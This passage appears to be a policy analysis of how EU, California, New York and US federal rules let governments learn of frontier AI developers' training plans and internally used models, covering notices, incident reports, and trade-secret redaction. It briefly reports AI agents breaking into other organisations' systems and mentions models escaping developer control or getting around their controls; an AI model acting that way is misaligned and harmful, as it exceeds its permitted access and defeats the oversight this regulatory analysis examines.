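- how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones in what they can do and how they tend to behave;
- any new or substantially changed safeguards that it plans for them.

The last item is a short safety roadmap, and the other two cover research methods and expected capabilities. The developer doesn't have to give the size or dates of its next training run, and a few vague paragraphs could count as "high-level". If a company wrote that it intends to use more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more help from its existing models, the AI Office would learn almost nothing. Measure 7.5 may lead to more disclosure because it calls for information on changes that affect risk in general, such as a new model design that greatly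 improves efficiency or a discovery that suggests a new way to increase capabilities.

Timing limits the report's value more than vagueness does. Developers have to submit it only when they put a model on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any changes that affect risk in general, but it can leave out the six-month outlook. So the AI Office might read about a company's plans three weeks after the launch.

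After that, developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or they will release a more capable one within a month. A company that doesn't change its current product while it trains a much stronger successor may therefore not have to update the report at the time when an update would be most useful.

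The code does deal with one of the companies' objections to sharing plans. Its preamble says that the AI Office will treat what signatories submit about future developments as subject to change, so a developer that changes its mind in good faith shouldn't have to worry about an old forecast counting as a broken promise. The same passage applies the Act's confidentiality rules to whatever a company submits.

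The AI Office also needs people who can use the forecasts. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting complained that nobody there was assigned to track frontier AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They recommended a safety unit of 100 people and a foresight unit.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the market. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that some violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent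 of OpenAI's forecast 2026 revenue of $36 billion is about $1.1 billion.

The first requests went out within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

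The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). The requests sent to these two companies concerned incidents over the summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to the same account, the AI Office wrote to the companies after deciding that the documents they had shared voluntarily were not enough. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

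All of these topics concern the present or the past, and the Commission's legal power to request information is also limited. According to Mondaq, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask for documents and other information necessary to show that a company is meeting its duties. The Commission could fairly ask a signatory why its six-month outlook was so vague, because the outlook is part of how the company shows compliance. A request for every training run planned over the next two years would be harder to justify. In a dispute like the one about the summer's incidents, a company could even argue that the model is still research and therefore outside the Act.

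### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comparable federal law. In a September 2026 explainer, CNA reported that AI developers have no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. That rule now applies to Anthropic but not to OpenAI.

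California has gone furthest to fill the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. According to CNA, the threshold for its main duties is $500 million in revenue. Kwon and Casper report that a large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, such as a model getting around the controls on it. The public can therefore learn how the company plans to assess its models without learning which models it plans to build.

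The developer must also publish a transparency report about a new frontier model before making it available to anyone outside the company. Because the duty applies only at release, the report comes too late to affect the model's training or its first use inside the company.

The most unusual part of SB 53 covers models that developers use internally. According to Kwon and Casper, large developers must send a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. The office can thus learn of a dangerous model that no customer has used, but it receives only the company's conclusions, without the test results behind them. If it takes a warning seriously, it can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

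Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must state in the report whether internal use was involved. CNA gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of what a frontier training run cost in 2025. A company that broke the rules repeatedly could owe much more, but bad publicity probably worries a large developer more than a single fine.

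*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind this design. Policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. It leaves it to companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and relies on government to check their claims.

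So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Kwon and Casper found no independent way for the state to check whether a company's summaries match what happens inside it. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity to test and assess models, and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They leave several basic questions open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Since working on their report, one of the writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

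The level of detail in a framework matters a good deal for roadmaps. If California accepts a framework that only promises to assess risks "regularly", readers can't tell when the next assessment is due. If the state expects the company to say which events trigger an assessment, such as doubling the computing power used in a training run, readers can at least recognise some of those events when they happen. Ziosi and colleagues also say California must respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. If that happened, a quarterly summary would be a slow way to follow a company's progress.

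New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 with provisions nearly identical to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It also requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California has no such register, so its officials must work out which companies the law covers. But New York's register identifies companies and not their models, so a registered developer can start a new training run without telling the state.

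The RAISE Act also sets a shorter usual deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. Illinois has followed with SB 315. Ziosi and colleagues describe both states' frameworks as inspired by SB 53.

### Models that stay inside the company

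Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the European and American rules handle internal deployment. The rules leave it unclear which internal models they cover, they require checks at fixed points although internal models keep changing, and they give regulators no independent way to find out what a company is running.

Kwon and Casper think that Europe's AI Act would cover most models in regular internal use because of how it defines its terms. The Act applies to a general-purpose model when a company places it on the market. A company can also put an AI system into service "for own use", and the Act's preamble says that a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. Employees nearly always use a model through some system that connects it to tools and files.

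The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a company using AI to speed up work on its next commercial model, because that is product development. Their reading is plausible but untested. A developer whose staff used the model only in San Francisco could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

California and New York mention internal use explicitly. Their laws require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law explains what counts as extensive. It could depend on how many employees use the model, how long they have used it or how much of the company's work relies on it. Ten researchers who let a model run experiments all night might change the next model more than a thousand employees who use it to write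 emails would.

Models change constantly while the checks on them are fixed, and this mismatch affects even the models that the laws clearly cover. The European code requires developers to update a Model Report when changes "materially" undermine the case that the model is safe, and the developer judges whether a change does so. The state laws let a company set its own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures.

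Suppose a company treats any improvement below 5 percent as minor, and its model gets 3 percent better on some measure of hacking skill each week. No single week's change is large enough to report, but after ten weeks the model is 34 percent better. The company could catch this cumulative change by comparing each version with the last one it assessed in full, and a regulator reading its framework should check whether it does. California's quarterly summaries somewhat limit how long such changes can go unreported, but an overseer who relies on them still sees the model only occasionally.

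The regulators' lack of information is the hardest gap to close. The Commission can demand documents about internal models that fall within the Act, but it first needs a reason to ask. For a model that never leaves the company, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to see mainly the general framework and, if something goes badly wrong, an incident report. Regulators receive a detailed account of what a model can do only when the model goes on the market. The Article 52 notice should help where it applies, because it gives the Commission a particular model to ask about.

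### The same model under each law

These differences are easiest to see with the invented developer. Suppose it makes its decision in January 2027, when New York's law will also be in force. It has more than $500 million in revenue, has some staff in New York, and already sells other models. It has signed the European code and plans to sell the new model in Europe. Training starts on April 1, takes 120 days, and is planned to use 10²⁷ operations, far above every law's threshold. The later stages fall in the same months as before. The developer sends its state summaries at the end of each calendar quarter.

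| Stage | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: decision to train | Perhaps a notice, if reserving the machines means the company "knows" the model will pass the threshold | Nothing | Nothing about the model, as the company has already registered |
| April: training | Notice by April 16 at the latest | Nothing | Nothing |
| August: internal use | No Model Report yet | Confidential risk summary at the end of September | Confidential risk summary at the end of September |
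| November: release | Model Report by the launch, or up to 15 business days later | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| First notice an overseer can count on | Mid-April | End of September | End of September |

The Commission hears of the model about five and a half months before either state does, but learns little more than that it is very large. The states learn something about its risks in September, eight months after the decision to build it and about two months after staff began using it. Their laws require a summary of risk assessments, not a list of models, so the states may still not get a clear description of this one. The public is not guaranteed any information before November.

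The AI Office may have had a hint much earlier. The company's framework for its previous model should contain an estimate of when the company will reach the next risk tier. If that estimate gave a 50 percent chance by autumn 2027, officials could compare it with the April notice and ask whether the new model was the one the company expected to reach that tier. They would have about four months before staff started using it. The code doesn't require officials to compare the two documents, so a busy office could easily miss the link.

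An accident could make the developer disclose the model sooner. If the model broke into another company's systems during a test in early September, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. If the state laws counted the break-in as a critical safety incident, the developer would also have to tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days. All three would then know about the model before the quarterly summaries arrived, but too late to change how the company had trained it.

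Now suppose that in July the developer decides never to sell the model and to use it only for research on the next one. It will owe no transparency report in November, because it isn't offering the model to anyone outside the company. It could also argue that it owes Europe no Model Report, although the Commission would know to ask because it received the notice in April. If the company had planned from the start to keep the model in-house, it might have claimed that Article 52 didn't apply and sent no notice. The quarterly summaries to California and New York would then be the only regular reports on the model that any government received.

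## Has any government asked for training plans in advance?

The US federal government asked once, in January 2024, when the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it thought were developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful AI models. Later that year the department proposed a rule requiring such companies to report planned training runs every quarter, but the rule never took effect. Federal measures since then have mostly concerned models that already exist.

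### The Commerce Department's survey and proposed rule

The survey grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind companies only if a law authorizes it, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about the industries that supply the country's defence.

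The order required the department to make developers report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers also had to report how they protected their models from theft and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

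The department issued the survey on January 26, 2024, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). By September it had received initial answers from major developers and computing providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Some companies have therefore probably told a government what they planned to train. The Act forbids the department to publish such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders don't know how detailed the answers were or what officials did with them.

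A survey captures plans on a single date. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regular reporting instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes an official describing the aim as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". Under the proposed rule, a company would have to notify the department each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to conduct one within six months. This threshold is ten times the one at which European law presumes systemic risk.

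Companies would also have to report any computing cluster, owned or planned, with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, even if they hadn't decided what to train on it. At that speed, a cluster would finish a 10²⁶-operation run in about 11 and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days.

The notice could be short because the detail would come afterwards. The department would send questions about planned training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get another 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. Officials could also ask about anything else relevant to the models' safety or national security, so they could probably have asked how much research a company planned to hand over to its existing models. The rule would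 have covered even models that the company never released.

The proposed rule would also have made it harder for a company to claim that it had no plans. After filing one notice, a developer would have had to file in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to affirm that it had nothing to report. A company that said it hadn't decided yet would therefore have been making a formal statement to the government. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) says that breaking the rule could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for these companies, but the risk of prison would presumably matter to their executives.

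The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them rich, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is hardly a heavy burden for a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run.

The department invited comments on the proposed rule until October 11, 2024. It particularly wanted advice on how often companies should report, where to set the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive". Storage seems the most serious of these problems, because companies were to send their notices to a departmental email address and one agency would have held the training plans of every leading American developer.

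### How much warning the rule would have given

Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The April 15 notice would have had to cover everything planned up to October 15, so if a company had already planned a run for September 1, the department would have learned of it 139 days before it started. If officials had sent their questions the same day, they would have had the answers by May 15, leaving 109 days to argue for a smaller run or better security. A company that always planned at least six months ahead would have given between three and six months' notice of every run, depending on the start date.

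If the company decides on April 20 to begin a run on July 1, it has just missed the April notice and first reports the run on July 15, two weeks after the start. Its answers to the department's questions might not arrive until August 14, when a 120-day run would be more than a third complete.

A company that wanted to avoid giving early notice could have scheduled its approvals for the day after each deadline. The rule applied to plans, but it didn't define when an idea becomes a plan. A duty to report any newly approved run within two weeks would have closed most of this gap. The department would then have learned of the July run by May 4, 58 days before it began.

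If the invented developer had decided by January 15, 2027 to start training on April 1, the department would have had 76 days' notice. If it had decided on January 20, its first American notice would not have been due until April 15, two weeks after training began and one day before the latest date for its notice to the European Commission.

The department had still not finalized the rule in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order on its first day in office in January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026), so the department no longer had an instruction to carry out. A president could still use the Defense Production Act to order another survey without asking Congress, although the next president could cancel it just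 as quickly.

### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

The Trump administration resisted most proposals that might slow AI down. According to Mondaq, it changed course after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and similar models proved able to find and exploit serious software weaknesses on their own. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

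Trump's executive order on frontier AI models creates a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, which officials use to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The departments involved are War, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Developers can work with them to establish whether "model(s) under development" qualify, according to the order's text as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

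If a model qualifies, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, who are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

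All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licences and prior approval, although some officials had publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

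The order covers models before their release, but not developers' plans for what to train next. The phrase "under development" would allow a company to start talking to officials while it was still training a model, but doesn't require it to. The designation also depends on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology could fall outside it.

Under the 30-day limit, if the hypothetical developer gave trusted partners its model on October 1, a month before release, the government's access could begin on September 1. By then, the company's own staff would have been using the model for about a month. The 90-day period in the May draft would have allowed access from July 3, before training had finished.

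The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of a model's development but gives the government less information about it. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

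The accord's signatories agreed to monitor what their models can do "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They are to watch for biological, chemical and cyber threats and make sure models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports.

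The Accord covers internal models from training onward, but the reports go no further than the company's own board, and the text has no provision for sharing future training plans with anyone. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although the text leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law.

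### Bills and proposals in Congress

Most of the AI oversight proposals Congress has discussed deal with models that are finished or on sale. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would require independent safety audits, incident reports and more openness about the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. It would also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. During that period, the federal rules could replace some of the state laws that now cover internal use of models.

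In September four senators introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, the bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect and how they guard against misuse, and to update these disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would enforce the requirement. The bill would not require companies to tell overseers anything about a model before its launch.

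The same month, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. They also considered giving the courts a role in blocking unsafe releases, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The power to demand proof could cover internal models, and perhaps plans, if Congress defined "reasonable steps" broadly enough. But Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules because he considered existing powers adequate.

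In a letter of September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to go further by setting binding standards and requiring independent audits. They wanted outsiders to examine models before companies deployed them, whether internally or externally. This review would come earlier than anything in the June order, though still after training.

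Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model's release or continued operation only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Regulators couldn't use this power to block a training plan, because they can't show that an untrained model poses an imminent risk.

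On October 26, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This information is closer to what a development roadmap contains. The Commerce rule could easily have missed it, because a developer could hand most of its research to AI systems without starting a larger training run or buying another chip, and so have no new event to report.

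A disclosure of this kind covers a company's internal models and how it uses them now, but it could also help an overseer look ahead. If AI systems ran a fifth of a company's experiments in one quarter and half in the next, an official would have good reason to ask what share the company expected by the end of the year. A law could require the company to answer.

### Checks before a model helps build its successor

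Within hours of each other on November 30, 2026, leaders of several of the largest AI companies called for limits on their own industry (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans in intelligence. Developers would prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. These ideas would affect future models, but they remain general principles, and neither includes a schedule for telling a government what a company plans to train.

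Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is more specific. It outlines federal legislation with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. They would also have to assess the risks before each training run and before internal use, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

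The waiting period applies to internal models. The hypothetical developer's 120-day run ends on July 30, so its researchers could not use the model to build a successor until at least September 28, or October 28 under the longer limit. The longer wait would give officials in California and New York about four weeks after their September risk summaries to raise concerns before the model could speed up further research.

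A risk assessment before training would have to cover the company's plans, because a company can't assess a run without describing it. How much this would help an overseer depends on who receives the assessment and when. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training. An agency can't block a run before it starts without knowing about the run, so in practice this power would require something like the Commerce Department's advance notices.

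David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit big companies by keeping small ones out. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. He has a point, because a start-up might struggle to pay for an audit of every model it adapts. A size threshold could exempt such companies, as the Commerce rule would have done, but small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

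Another difficulty is deciding what counts as using a model to build the next one. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a rule against self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He is generally wary of new regulation, but he thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to evaluate internal models before they help develop their successors, and he accepts short delays for safety tests. He questions who would set the criteria and judge the results, because he doesn't think a company's own assessment would be enough.

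Lorica is less convinced by proposals to make companies release a model to the public three to nine months before using it in their own research. Ordinary customers wouldn't give the model access to a developer's research tools and training systems, so their use of it might reveal little about what it would do with that access.

Anthropic has started a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is allowed. Risk assessments have a similar weakness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports them but doesn't know how to write the requirement so that it would be hard for a reluctant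 company to game.

Tech Trenches has a stronger complaint about a delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the November date, so no outsider can confirm the delay. The blogger does believe that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

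If the Commerce rule had been in force, Anthropic would have had to list the November run in its July 15 notice, as long as it had planned the run by then. Officials could have asked for the start date and compared it with later notices to see whether Anthropic had slowed down, but the confidentiality rules would have stopped them from telling the public.

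## What may a developer redact or refuse to hand over?

If a government demanded a training plan, the developer would probably object that the plan was a trade secret. It would often be right, but under present rules trade secret status mainly lets it keep the plan from the public. American state laws let a company redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes. European officials can receive trade secrets but must protect them. When a regulator doesn't see a plan, it is usually because no law requires the company to send it.

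### Why most of a roadmap would qualify

Information legally counts as a trade secret if a company guards it and gains commercial value from its secrecy, though state and federal definitions differ in the details. Information the public already knows can't qualify, as Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*.

Hattingh lists AI company assets that could pass this test, including computing power, research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could be a trade secret. Together, these cover most of what a development roadmap contains.

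Vague plans are harder to protect than detailed ones. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh points out that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, because a competitor could copy it directly. A schedule showing which data a model will train on at each stage is that kind of information, but a competitor would learn almost nothing from a statement that the company will train a larger model next year.

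A company also loses trade secret protection for anything it publishes. OpenAI can't claim its March 2028 target for an automated researcher as a trade secret, and Anthropic can't claim the spending commitments in its prospectus. A company can share a plan with a supplier or investor without losing protection, provided that they have agreed to keep it confidential.

Companies have little reason to be strict about what they count as a trade secret. Often nobody settles whether an item qualifies until the question reaches a court, and until then a company can treat every doubtful item as if it did.

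### The redaction rules in California, New York and Europe

Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact a document the law requires it to publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the information. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

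The allowance for redacting trade secrets covers only the developer's own. Martinez (2025) explains that a developer could still redact another company's secrets by arguing that federal or state law requires it, but that it is unclear what justification would be enough. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but this may not include details the developer could have left out. A developer that volunteers information about its chip supplier might therefore breach its contract.

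New York allows redactions on much the same grounds if they are "necessary", according to the law firm Davis Polk. As first signed in December 2025, the state's RAISE Act also required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law and may have removed this duty.

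These clauses depend heavily on the word "necessary", which is hard to enforce. Hattingh studied four state bills two weeks before SB 53 became law, and found that none had specific rules on what counted as sufficient justification for a redaction, or a procedure for contesting one. California's was the only bill that didn't let the attorney general request the unredacted text. The copy that a Californian developer has to keep would therefore matter mostly after something went wrong, when investigators or a court might order the company to produce it.

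SB 53's redaction clause applies to what a developer publishes, not to its confidential quarterly summaries of internal risks. But the developer writes those summaries itself, so it can often leave a plan out without redacting anything.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must secure the data they obtain against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it.

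A developer can therefore object to a request because it asks for more than necessary, but not merely because the answer is a trade secret. The duty to delete could make it harder to follow a company's plans over several years, because an old forecast is most useful when officials can compare it with what happened. The AI Office could reasonably argue for keeping forecasts while it is still supervising the company, and it would do well to say so before the first ones are due for deletion.

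### Pesticides, cigarettes and the Fifth Amendment

A stricter American law that made companies publish even genuine trade secrets would raise a constitutional problem. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule.

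To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on their effects on health and the environment. From 1972, federal law let companies mark parts of their submissions as trade secrets and guaranteed the confidentiality of those parts. Congress changed the law in 1978, allowing the EPA to disclose much of the data.

The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it handed over the data. Monsanto had one for data submitted under the promise of secrecy, so publishing that data would be a taking. It had none for data submitted after the 1978 change, because it knew the new terms and chose to sell pesticides anyway. It also had none for data from before 1972, when no such promise existed.

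The Court left the whole law in place, although Hattingh writes that it struck down part of it. The Court set aside a lower court's order against the agency, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. A state might likewise save a disclosure law by offering to pay for the secrets it publishes. That would be awkward in AI, where a company could claim that a single training method was worth billions of dollars.

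Lower courts have sometimes protected companies that had no promise of confidentiality. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so might reduce public health risks. According to Hattingh, the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect confidentiality because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

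Hattingh fears that SB 53 and the laws modelled on it will create a similar tradition for AI. For example, a developer might spend $50 million on a new way of testing models in 2027, when the law lets it redact every trade secret. If California repeals the exemption in 2030 and requires publication, the developer can argue that it invested in reliance on the old rule. This argument gets a little easier to make each year the exemption stands.

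This worry applies more to methods than to roadmaps, because a testing method might stay valuable for a decade, while a plan for next year's training runs will be out of date in two years. Most of the plans that mattered in 2031 would have been written after the law changed, so they would be in the same position as the data Monsanto submitted after 1978. A court that read *Monsanto* as broadly as the tobacco judges did might still side with the developer, but a state that had given plenty of warning would have a good argument against the developer's claim.

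### Hattingh's two changes

Hattingh wants states to limit the trade-secret exemption before companies come to rely on it. A developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The developer could still redact it on other grounds, such as national security.

He would also let the state challenge redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. Before overruling the developer, the state would have to hear its case and consider other ways of disclosing the information the public needs. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already let governments contest secrecy claims.

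The best argument against the public-interest exception comes from Hattingh's own later article, which argues that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are fairly safe from lawsuits, partly because they exempt trade secrets. An exception would weaken that protection, and if a company won a temporary block on the law, the public might lose disclosures it gets today. Hattingh also accepts, when discussing another California law, that disclosure to regulators might satisfy some of the public's interest in what companies keep secret.

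The procedure for challenging redactions is easier to defend, and states could adopt it without the exception. On its own, it would make public only information that was never a trade secret, which the Fifth Amendment doesn't protect as one, and the attorney general could read the rest. Hattingh would probably object, correctly, that the public still wouldn't learn of genuine trade secrets about real dangers. With a roadmap, though, officials are usually the people most able to act on such a secret, and they would have it.

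A state could also offer companies a benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits, in return for disclosure. Hattingh suggests that disclosure looks less like a seizure of property if companies choose it in this way. The protection might appeal to developers who worry that their written plans will be shown to a jury.

### xAI's case against California

A California case is now testing some of these arguments. AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources of the data and when the company collected it. It has no exemption for trade secrets. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

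xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued three days before the law took effect. In a January motion it called AB 2013 a regime that "hands competitors a roadmap" for how it develops and trains its models, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. The company claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

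Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he decided only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

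Hattingh thinks xAI's argument about trade secrets is weak because the law requires so little detail. A company can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, and neither identified the specific datasets it used, according to Mondaq. These summaries make xAI's fears look exaggerated, but they also show how little outsiders learn from a law that is easy to defend on these grounds. In a roadmap with as little detail, a company might state only that it plans to train more models using a large amount of computing power.

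xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At a hearing on November 18, 2026, the three judges seemed sceptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, as Popular AI (2026) recounts in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had published no decision by November 28, and developers still have to comply with AB 2013.

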